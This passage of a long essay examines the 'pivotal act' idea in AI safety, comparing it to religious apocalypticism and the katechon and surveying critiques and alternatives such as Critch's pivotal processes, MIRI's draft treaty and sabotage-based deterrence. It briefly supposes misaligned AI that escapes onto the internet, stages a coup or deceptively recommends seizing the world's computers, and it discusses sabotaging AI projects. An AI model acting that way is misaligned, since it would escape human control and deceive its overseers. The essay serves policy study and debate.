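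A group that had carried out a pivotal act would have a similar problem. If it burned all the GPUs and nobody died of AI, people who had never believed in the danger would see the outcome they expected. But claims about disasters that never happened can be tested. Atmospheric scientists can estimate how much ozone the world would have lost without the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals, because they understand the chemistry. The Aetherius Society has no comparable evidence about the California earthquake. A group that stopped dangerous AI would need such evidence, for example records of the systems it had stopped and how they behaved in tests.

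Avertive apocalypticism therefore fits the pivotal act better than the last battle does on two points, because its outcome is uncertain and people have to act to prevent disaster. It fits less well on who gives the instructions. In most of Wojcik's cases, believers think a god, a saint or a visitor from space has told them what to do, and that human effort works only if it follows those orders. He does extend the idea to secular warnings, including Jonathan Schell's book on nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*, and Rachel Carson's on pesticides, *Silent Spring*. Since the category includes both Carson's book and the Spiritual Energy Batteries, placing a warning in it doesn't show whether the warning is sound.

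Avertive apocalypticism also includes mass murder. Wessinger, drawing on the historian David Redles, counts the Holocaust as a case, because the Nazis believed that Jews would kill Germans unless Germans killed them first. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery about a Jewish plot to rule the world, helped convince them of this. They also expected the murders to bring collective salvation for Germans. Wojcik says only that avertive ideas may have influenced the Nazis.

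Lueken's followers praying in Queens and the Nazis all believed they were saving their world, but from different threats. Lueken's followers blamed everyone's sins, including their own, so their remedy was to change their own behavior. The Nazis blamed a group of people and set out to destroy it. In the pivotal-act argument the threat is a kind of machine, and a plan that disables chips and leaves people alone fits that view. But people design and run the machines, and an advocate who began to see rival researchers as the threat would have moved toward the murderous kind of avertive belief, even if the danger from AI was real.

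### The restrainer

Some believers want only a delay. Wojcik mentions Seventh-day Adventists who have tried to postpone events they expect before Christ's return, such as a law requiring worship on Sunday, to gain "greater opportunity to preach that it was at hand". Their reasoning is close to that of someone who would stop AI development for ten years to give alignment researchers time to finish.

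2 Thessalonians 2:6–7 describes a figure whose only role is to delay the "man of lawlessness", whom later Christians identified with the Antichrist. Once this figure is out of the way, the lawless one will appear and Jesus will destroy him. The figure is called the *katechon*, Greek for "the restrainer". Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* notes that the letter uses the word once for a thing and once for a person, and that the figure appears nowhere else in the Bible. The letter's writer doesn't explain what the restrainer is because, he says, his readers already know.

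Early Christians often took the restrainer to be the Roman Empire. Around 197, Tertullian, a Christian writer in Carthage, told the Roman authorities that Christians prayed for the empire because it was holding off the end of the world. In the Middle Ages, some writers gave the role to the Holy Roman Empire. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, adds that Christians commonly connected the restrainer with Romans 13, where the ruler carries a sword to punish wrongdoers. The restrainer could therefore use force, but it could not save anyone. *The modern Epimetheus* (2022) points out that holding back the Antichrist also meant holding back the return of Christ.

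Carl Schmitt, the legal theorist of Nazism whom Thiel draws on, made the idea political again in the twentieth century. He had watched Germany's Weimar Republic collapse and was preoccupied with how a state could hold off chaos. In 1947 he wrote in his diary that it must be possible to name a katechon for every period since Christ, because without one "we would not be present anymore". Critical Legal Thinking's *Carl Schmitt* (2018) quotes the scholar Michael Hoelzl, who thinks Schmitt used the katechon to justify a total state.

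Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt wanted the end to come. Some read him as an apocalyptic thinker who longed for a bloody decisive battle, a phrase he used in 1922. *The modern Epimetheus* argues that he wanted to prevent one, and calls his position avertive apocalypticism without any hope of a millennium. That seems the better reading of his later work, but it doesn't make him less alarming. He supported the Nazi regime and, according to UnHerd, thought it might be a bulwark against something worse, such as Bolshevism.

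Others have since named their own restrainers. Patriarch Kirill of Moscow has given the role to Russia, while Thiel warns that any katechon may turn into the Antichrist. Palaver, in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires*, worries that the world is coming to resemble Schmitt's scheme of large regions under imperial rule. In the 1950s, the sociologist Hans Freyer, from whom Schmitt took some of his ideas on the subject, listed milder restraining forces, including family, faith and friendship.

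In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) calls Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium a "regulatory katechon". He doesn't discuss pivotal acts, but an act that only stops dangerous AI fits the description at least as well. Such an act uses force to hold off a catastrophe and leaves salvation to somebody else. Like a katechon, it also holds back good as well as harm, since stopping superintelligence would delay any cures it might find along with any disaster it might cause. Andreessen is objecting to the delay in cures when he calls slowing AI down "a form of murder".

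Schmitt's earlier work on dictatorship offers an even closer parallel. *From the Commissary Dictator to the Katechon* (Collison, 2021) traces the idea to that work. A commissary dictator, on the ancient Roman model, receives a limited task and suspends the law only until the state is safe. A sovereign dictator abolishes the old order and founds a new one. MIRI drew almost the same distinction when it moved from a sovereign AI to a task AGI. There is no sign that MIRI took this from Schmitt, and anyone who wants emergency power without permanent rule has to draw a similar distinction.

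The restrainer in 2 Thessalonians eventually fails because God has decided that it will. People who want to buy time with a pivotal act hope that someone will solve alignment before the restraint ends, so that the danger will be gone by then. But Wei Dai objected that people could simply make new GPUs. To keep the restraint in place, whoever burned the old ones would have to watch the world's chip factories for years. The act resembles Revelation 20 because it is a single stroke, but years of enforcement would turn it into a kind of government.

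That government would need a rule for when to stop. The Roman dictator's term was six months, but nobody can say in advance how long alignment research will take. The people enforcing the pause would probably also judge whether the research was finished, and they could sincerely believe, year after year, that one more year was necessary.

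## Why do critics oppose planning a pivotal act, and what do they propose instead?

Andrew Critch thinks planning a pivotal act does harm years before anyone has to decide when the emergency is over. In the first of two essays from 2022, he imagines an institution that intends to use AGI one day to shut down every other AGI project by force. His examples of force include hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, flooding the media with AI-written campaigns against them, and demonstrating a powerful weapon and then making demands. The institution has to start hiring now, even though the AGI might never arrive.

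### What the intention does

An institution planning a pivotal act must hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects other organizations to notice this and stop cooperating. As the institution grows, its members will no longer all know one another, and they may suspect that a newcomer with ordinary opinions would betray the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

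The competitors will probably hear about the plan, because people change jobs and talk. They will then fear a raid on their datacenters, and even fear for their own safety if the raid goes wrong. That gives them a reason to build AGI first and take more risks to do it. In the race model, the plan raises their enmity, because a rival that won safely would now destroy their work.

Critch presents these claims as predictions. He had no cases to study, because he knew of no successful AI company that planned a pivotal act. Elon Musk's fear of Demis Hassabis gives him some support, since it was mostly a fear of what Hassabis supposedly intended. The prediction about distrust inside the institution is less certain, because armies prepare for violent emergencies for decades without collapsing, though they also answer to governments and courts.

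One reader of Critch's second essay replied that a lab's early intentions hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would talk the lab out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. But the distrust and racing would come before the AGI existed to advise anyone. The lab would also have to know that the advice was honest, since a deceptive AI seeking control of the world's computers might well recommend a pivotal act.

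### Who should hold the off switch?

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first safe AGI project leaves the others running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. He would say, though, that "the world" let this happen, not the first project. He denies that the first project must therefore destroy the others' hardware. Before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

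He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. It also requires the premise that outsiders will not act in time, which Yudkowsky does believe. Both can cite the White House accord, because it commits leading developers to safety controls but does not limit the pace of development.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a reckless country is building one. Devices that disable electronics would be much better for this than bombs. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use such tools themselves. John Geary was the city's chief magistrate when he ordered a house blown up to stop the San Francisco fire, and people would have judged the order differently if it had come from a rival landlord.

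### The AI immune system

The second essay, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), separates the change that humanity needs from the way it comes about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This system would result from a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and from a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the devices, built them and installed them in their own territories.

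Critch thinks the process would be safer because it changes the world a piece at a time. He thinks it would also cause less alarm, and no company would have to employ people willing to break into other companies. He admits that coordinating so many institutions would be very difficult and doesn't predict that they will succeed. He asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe.

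In a comment under Critch's essay, Yudkowsky challenged him to define "way more secure" and to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse emitters, including how it would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vaguer. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote.

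Other readers saw similar problems in the engineering. One, who had worked on secure hardware, thought the emitters would probably be explosive warheads, so a false alarm could mean firing a missile into China or Russia. Another pointed out that an imprecise detector would either shut down harmless computers or miss the rogue AI. A precise one would need constant updates to recognize new kinds of AI, and every update could give an attacker a way in. The hardware specialist would have had people review each alarm, but thought ordinary errors might cause the system to fail before any hacker did.

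Yudkowsky is right about the example, because a system that can disable computers anywhere requires surveillance and force, and somebody has to decide what happens to a country that won't take part. But his reply doesn't show that the system needs a dictatorship. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material in many countries for decades without governing any of them. His reply also doesn't refute Critch's comparison, because a coercive system that several governments control openly could still be less dangerous than one that a single company controls in secret.

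But the nuclear precedent also supports Yudkowsky's argument. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and the world survived. If he is right about superintelligence, the world would not survive even one such failure, so a pivotal process would have to work much better than nuclear inspection has.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, added that "safer" has two meanings. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held back new tests, which made it less likely that a faulty test would hurt somebody but more likely that the virus would. A rule against pivotal acts might similarly prevent harm from the acts while leaving people exposed to harm from AI. He welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but didn't want people to shun anyone who talked about pivotal acts. He argued that even if there is only a 10 percent chance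 that humanity will need a pivotal act, it would be better to have thought about it beforehand.

Critch could answer that openly debating a pivotal act differs from a lab secretly planning one. A university can study whether a city should ever demolish houses during a fire, and it doesn't need to buy explosives to do so.

### Heroes and safety engineers

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, would rather drop the term "pivotal act." He thinks it artificially divides actions into the few that save the world and the many that don't count, and encourages people to look for heroic ones. "Heroic changes are mostly not the way you improve safety of complex systems," he wrote in the discussion of Raymond Arnold's essay on the term.

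Kulveit's example is a nuclear power plant. A team of commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody would design a plant around that possibility. Engineers make plants safe with many separate protections, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread. Kulveit thinks AI could become safer in the same way. For example, developers may find that aligned systems also perform and sell better. Pressures like this might together change the course of AI development without any single event that looked important at the time.

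Bensinger objected that we can infer little about AGI from a general rule about complex systems, because AGI would be new in history. He also suspected that gradual plans seem promising because people leave out the details. Arnold similarly worried about plans that all sound helpful but, even together, would never end the dangerous period.

A hypothetical example shows where Kulveit and Bensinger disagree. Suppose there are twenty careless AI developers, and each year a campaign persuades a fifth of those who remain to take safety seriously. After ten years about two are left. If either of them can kill everyone, somebody still has to stop them, even though the campaign would count as a great success in most industries. Kulveit's layers of protection work only if the world can survive a failure in one of them.

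In the discussion of Critch's essay, Kulveit guessed that planned pivotal acts had a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave the same odds that pivotal processes will be what saves the future, if anything does.

### Christiano's answer to "AGI Ruin"

Paul Christiano gives reasons to think the world could survive a careless developer. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", he accepts much of the danger, including a good chance of a sudden coup by AI systems. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided", because aligned AI could lower the risk in several smaller ways. It could help with alignment research and show convincingly what unaligned AI might do. It could also use up what he calls "free energy", meaning opportunities an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, a new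 AI can't steal much computing power if other AIs have already found and fixed the security holes.

This depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities. Yudkowsky pictures an AI that suddenly becomes able to build weapons nobody else understands. Christiano thinks that slightly weaker AIs will have transformed research before any AI can do this. So far, AI in 2026 looks more like what Christiano described, since it does a growing share of the laboratories' research and has not overpowered anybody. He also expected such systems to speed up alignment research, but that helps only if alignment keeps pace with everything else AI is speeding up.

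Christiano's political objection is harder to answer. He argues that a lab strong enough to take away everyone's powerful computers would also be strong enough to "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". Governments would correctly see the lab as a threat to their existence, even if it said it would stop after one task. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully they would respond.

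Christiano also thinks the chance of an effective policy to restrain AI is much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival. He concedes that such a policy would be an unusual success, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his opinion of how people handle new dangers. But to prefer the pivotal act, someone would need to be extremely confident that politics will fail, and Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

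### The unilateralist's curse

Even a lab with good intentions might carry out a pivotal act because it misjudges the act's value, and the chance that some lab does so rises with the number of labs. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) study situations in which several people, who all want what is best for everyone, could each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts only on their own judgment, the step happens more often than it should, because only one person has to overestimate its value.

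Suppose a particular pivotal act would do more harm than good, and each group able to carry it out has an independent 10 percent chance of concluding the opposite. If every group acts on its own conclusion, the chance of a mistake is:

| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

With five groups, requiring a majority would cut the chance of a mistaken act from 41 percent to less than 1 percent. Requiring all five to agree would make a mistaken act almost impossible, but it would also make a good act easy to block. If each group had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good act, at least one would block it 41 percent of the time.

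The curse is weakest while only one lab has AGI, because only one lab's judgment can go wrong. Yudkowsky expects that period to be short. The labs' errors would also not be fully independent, since they read the same research and might consult similar AIs. That makes it less likely that one lab will be wrong alone, but it also raises the chance that they will all be wrong together, in which case a vote wouldn't help much.

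The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes as a remedy a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a rebuttal posted online, notes that the paper itself concedes that history does not clearly support the principle. Societies have benefited from people who published or invented things that most of their contemporaries would have forbidden. But the case for consulting others first is much stronger for a pivotal act, because nobody could undo a failed one that released a misaligned AGI, whereas others could usually answer a bad book or abandon a bad invention.

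### MIRI's treaty

MIRI itself has shifted its work toward policy and communications, a change that its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) dates to mid-2023. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out the text of a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence prematurely.

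The United States and China would lead the coalition, because neither could stop AI alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it would probably take a couple of years before a third country caught up, so the rules would have to apply everywhere.

The treaty bans training an AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is fewer than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so anyone who wanted to break the limit sooner would have to hide far more chips.

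Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, too few for the treaty to require monitoring. They therefore want governments to restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

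Inspectors would visit suspicious sites within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, and whistleblowers could get asylum. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a long record of success. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would give up some of the benefits of AI, end the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. But they think superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer.

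Scher and colleagues wanted their draft treaty to halt AI development before AI could automate much of AI research. They warned that after that point, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. AI already does some of that research, so a treaty signed today might need those extra controls.

### Deterrence by sabotage

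In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival governments to stop one another from building superintelligence, even without a treaty. If one country seems close to building it, the others have to fear that the country will lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. They will therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects this will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

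The sabotage could begin with spying and then move to hidden tampering, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, and missile strikes on datacenters only if those failed. To keep such a conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step means, build datacenters far from cities and let inspectors confirm that ordinary AI services are harmless. They hope the standoff will eventually give way to better relations, and then to a slow, internationally supervised effort to build superintelligence.

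Two months before this paper warned against a bid for AI dominance, Alexandr Wang bought an advertisement telling Donald Trump to win the AI war. The paper supports having better chips and drones, so the two positions are compatible if that is what winning means.

Deterrence avoids the most dangerous part of a pivotal act, since nobody has to build an AGI to carry it out. But a project is in danger if any one rival thinks it poses an unacceptable risk, so the unilateralist's curse also applies to governments with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles may be the only threat left, and the standoff will be much less stable.

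Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary halt, arguing that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and that countries break treaties that aren't backed by "the threat of force". Their criticism doesn't apply to MIRI's draft, which provides for force.

### The idea returns, and governments take small steps

The pivotal act still has defenders, and some have tried to make it gentler. One is Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that warns the public about AI. In a 2025 essay listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, he argues that keeping people from replacing burned GPUs would mean suppressing humanity forever. He proposes that an aligned superintelligence instead show the world what it could do, explain the danger, and switch itself off without harming anyone. People could then choose whether to regulate AI.

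Someone had made a similar suggestion about two years earlier, in the discussion under *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*. One participant replied that governments that had watched an AI almost take over would probably try to build their own, and gave the plan less than a 10 percent chance of working. The history of the atomic bomb supports this objection. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up work on the Soviet bomb. Barten's plan also needs an aligned superintelligence before it can begin, so it doesn't help solve the hardest part of the problem.

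Governments have taken some steps that need no superintelligence. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

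Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In 2023 he had already supported an international AI agency like the one for nuclear energy, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a treaty to limit AI training.

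Critch's pivotal process would have to start with modest steps like these. So would MIRI's treaty, which Scher and colleagues would introduce in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence building. But a process is pivotal only if it eventually changes what developers can do. Sharing alerts about incidents doesn't impose limits, though it may help persuade governments that they need them.

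### Is an enforced treaty a pivotal act?

A successful halt would be a pivotal act by Arbital's definition if it greatly raised humanity's chance of a good future. Critch would presumably call it a pivotal process, because many governments would take part in stages. Who may use force and what they need to have built first matter more than which term applies.

| Plan | Who decides to use force? | AGI needed first? | How can a target avoid it? |
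|---|---|---|---|
| One lab burns all GPUs | The lab | Yes | It probably can't |
| AI immune system | Several states and companies | Not stated | By not running rogue AI |
| Threatened sabotage | Any rival power | No | By giving up the bid for dominance |
| MIRI's treaty | Any member state, with later review | No | By obeying published limits |

A treaty relies on inspectors, satellites and, in the worst case, bombers, all of which governments already have. Governments don't have to run an AGI that nobody knows how to align to stop others from building one. If the treaty fails, the AI race may resume, or war may even break out, but the failure doesn't itself create a misaligned AGI.

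MIRI's draft agreement would still be coercive. Article XII lets a member state sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if it has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Force must be a last resort, and the attacker must publicly explain its reasons and may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate. Critch wanted emergency tools for destroying AI hardware to be held by someone other than AI developers, and the draft gives them to governments.

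However, one government could still attack alone, and the coalition would review the attack only afterward. The reviewing council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. If several governments judged the same ambiguous evidence separately, the most alarmed one would decide for everyone whether to attack.

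Requiring the council's approval before a strike would solve that problem but give both the United States and China a veto, even when one of them was the suspect. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of an unnecessary strike because they think a single missed project could kill everyone. A government that thought this less likely would have good reason to insist on approval first.

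## Does the likeness to religious prophecy count against the arguments?

If a government thought warnings about superintelligence had no better basis than Veronica Lueken's prophecy of a comet, it would have no reason to sign MIRI's treaty, let alone bomb a datacenter to enforce it. Some writers who notice that talk about AI resembles religion conclude that governments should discount the warnings. Others leave open whether the warnings are true, and one thinks the new religion itself threatens human survival.

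### Salvation by uploading

The comparison takes its usual name from *Apocalyptic AI* by Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion. Geraci found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books about robots: alienation from the world, longing for a new, heavenly world, and new bodies to live in there. The most influential of these books were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, and people to survive by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers.

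Moravec is alienated from the body, which learns slowly and then dies. He called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death. In his new world, intelligent machines spread through the universe and turn it into one enormous computer, where simulations bring back the dead. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that even the timetable matches the one in Revelation. Technology first produces a paradise on Earth and then replaces biological life, much as Christ reigns for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears.

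This dualism puts mind and machine on the good side and the body on the bad side, so there is no enemy army. But victory is assured, which it isn't in the race and pivotal-act arguments. Kurzweil thinks a "Law of Accelerating Returns" drives progress toward the great change, and Moravec also considers the change inevitable, whereas Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky are afraid of losing. Geraci's comparison therefore works best for the hope of uploading minds, which neither argument needs. Someone can think uploading impossible and still fear that a superintelligence will kill everyone.

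In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) examines the public influence of these ideas. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional committee later cited his predictions in a report. In a survey Geraci advertised on a robotics website, 30 percent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. But when Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims before. The ideas seem to have affected funding and publicity more than engineering.

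Geraci also shows that a society can adopt robots without adopting the Western story about them. In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and some Japanese writers treat robots as part of a world that is already sacred. He wants people to openly debate the religious claims in popular science, "whether or not they are plausible", and doesn't try to settle whether the predictions are right.

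### Stronger conclusions from the same likeness

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, criticizes Geraci for leaving out race. Ali's *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019) links fear of AI to the anxiety of people who see white dominance under challenge. He traces this anxiety from the Crusades, when Joachim of Fiore identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure, through Columbus, who held views derived from Joachim's. Ali suggests that talk of existential risk is a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for keeping that dominance. He wants readers to judge its plausibility politically rather than scientifically.

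That can't be enough, because analyzing the politics of the people giving a warning can't establish what a machine will do. People in China argue for AI safety rules too. Ali makes a stronger point when he asks whom the experts mean by "us". He cites a 2017 issue of *Wired* on the end of the world, which pictured six of "Earth's Guardians", all white Europeans.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) makes a similar point about who would benefit from a technological paradise. Thelot describes a six-step pattern in stories about the end of the world. A corrupt world hears a prophecy, suffers a time of trial and comes close to destruction, and then a higher power intervenes and utopia follows. In the AI version, the higher power is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot infers that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

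The pattern fits too many cases to support this. Thelot's own secular example of the fifth step is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit the pattern too, and ignoring it would be a terrible mistake. Thelot also combines people who disagree, taking the prophecy of paradise from Moravec and Kurzweil and the danger from Yudkowsky, who would like to cancel the trial altogether.

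Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, objects to dismissing hopes and fears about technology as millennial hysteria, but he thinks millennial habits of mind do produce predictable errors. People may overestimate a catastrophe, underestimate it because they expect a happy ending, or decide that nothing they do matters. He finds the same impulses in revolutionary socialism and fascism, so atheists may make these errors too. The likeness is better used as a reason to check a forecast for these errors and then assess what remains.

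Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, uses the comparison with religious prophecy as a warning. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres separates the belief that digital minds will inevitably replace humanity from the belief that they should. The computer scientist Richard Sutton appears to hold both, since he has argued that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should embrace it. Torres considers such ideologies as serious a threat as thermonuclear war, because people who hold them are building AI.

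This is a reason to worry more about AI, although Torres overstates how many people it applies to. Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley thinks digital replacement is inevitable, but supports this mainly with quotations from prominent people and a secondhand account of a lunch in Palo Alto. Torres also includes Yudkowsky, because he once said he would in principle trade humanity for superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life. But Yudkowsky added that people did not face that choice, and he has spent years trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

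### When ancestry matters

Kepler's astronomy had religious roots, but he was still right that planets move in ellipses. Religious roots would discredit people's confidence in a belief about AI only if they would hold the belief whatever the evidence, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading whatever the temperature.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan finds medieval religious precursors for both sides of the AI debate. He compares the distinction between aligned and unaligned AI to the distinction between what God actually does and everything God could do. He likens those who want AI without restraint to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who hoped to become divine by rejecting morality. If having a religious precursor were enough to refute a view, both sides would be refuted. Ordinary confidence that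 technology will keep making life better might be refuted too, since Löwith argued that the whole idea of progress is secularized eschatology.

A better test is how people respond to evidence. William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return by March 1844. When that date passed, his followers settled on October 22, which also passed. Kokotajlo's team has also changed its dates for powerful AI, but before they had passed and in both directions. It moved them later after publishing *AI 2027*, then much earlier in November 2026, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. People who are trying to follow the evidence behave this way, though they may still misread it. Some other believers in AI doom probably do accept it because the story is gripping.

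### Extinction without judgment

Moynihan also thinks human extinction is a modern idea, distinct from the religious apocalypse. In an apocalypse, the moral order of the universe finally prevails. Extinction ends that order and, in his words, "heralds only the ending of sense", because nobody remains to care about right and wrong and the physical universe carries on.

Revelation differs greatly from the story of the paperclip machine. The martyrs in Revelation can bear their suffering because God will avenge them and the dead will live again. If a machine turns everybody into paperclips, nobody receives justice, and the righteous meet the same fate as the wicked. A person who wanted the comforts of religion without God would be unlikely to choose this story.

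The hope attached to the fear can bring the comforts back. Moynihan follows Blumenberg in thinking that secular ideas, though sensible in themselves, get stretched to meet expectations that Christianity left behind. He sees this in the hope that an aligned AGI will give history a perfect final state, which people could lock in and spread across the universe. He suspects that he stretched some ideas this way in his own 2020 book on extinction.

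He would rather make the world "survivable rather than solved", a useful distinction for sorting AI proposals. MIRI's treaty is meant to secure survival and leave the rest for later. Scott Alexander hopes for a superintelligence that would "kill Moloch dead", which is much closer to solving the world. Someone could have good evidence for the danger without any evidence that a perfect future would follow it.

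### Two hundred failed dates

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than two hundred predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The failure of past predictions doesn't prove that predictions of human extinction are wrong, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

Suppose people had made 200 predictions of extinction, each with an independent 1 percent chance of coming true. Humanity's chance of surviving all of them would be about 13 percent. If each had only a 0.01 percent chance, humanity's chance would be 98 percent. Survivors in either case would look back on 200 failed predictions, so they couldn't tell from the count which risk they had faced. Some philosophers reply that survival is evidence for the lower risk, since it makes humanity about seven times as likely to survive. Others think survivors can't learn anything from a fact they were bound to observe.

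However, this defense doesn't cover most religious predictions, which would have left plenty of witnesses if they had come true. Lueken's disasters would have spared a quarter of humanity, and everyone would have noticed the return of Christ. The failure of these predictions is good evidence against the methods that produced them, such as calculating dates from the Book of Daniel, but much weaker evidence against predictions reached in other ways.

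How much the failed prophecies weaken the arguments depends on which predictions are grouped together. If 200 predictions of the end have all failed, a standard rule puts the chance that the next one is right at 1 in 202, or about half a percent. Even that chance of eight billion deaths amounts to about 40 million expected deaths. But it is hard to see why an argument about machine learning should be grouped with Miller's arithmetic.

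Scientists' warnings about technology and the environment seem a closer match for the arguments about AI, and their record is mixed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. But the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen.

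AI researchers have an embarrassing record of their own. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. De Garis's predicted date for storing a bit on every atom was also wrong. More recently, though, forecasters have often underestimated progress, and a critic who cites Simon's mistake as a reason for doubt has to count those errors too. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts in 2021 and reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected the best AI to score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50 percent.

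### Who profits

Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, argues that predictions of paradise and apocalypse are both good for business. AI companies benefit from rules that make it harder for newcomers to compete, and defense contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilization at some unspecified time can keep attracting investors for years because it is almost impossible to check.

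These incentives are real and account for much of what people emphasize. They help explain why a company seeking investment talks about curing every disease, and why Altman's talk of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" struck an American official as a sales pitch. They are also a reason to discount claims by people who stand to gain from them when nobody else can check those claims.

But motives can't settle whether a claim is true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Both sides also have incentives, since Andreessen's firm profits if governments do not regulate AI. If self-interest discredits Altman's warnings, it should discredit Andreessen's reassurances as well, and the evidence about AI remains unchanged.

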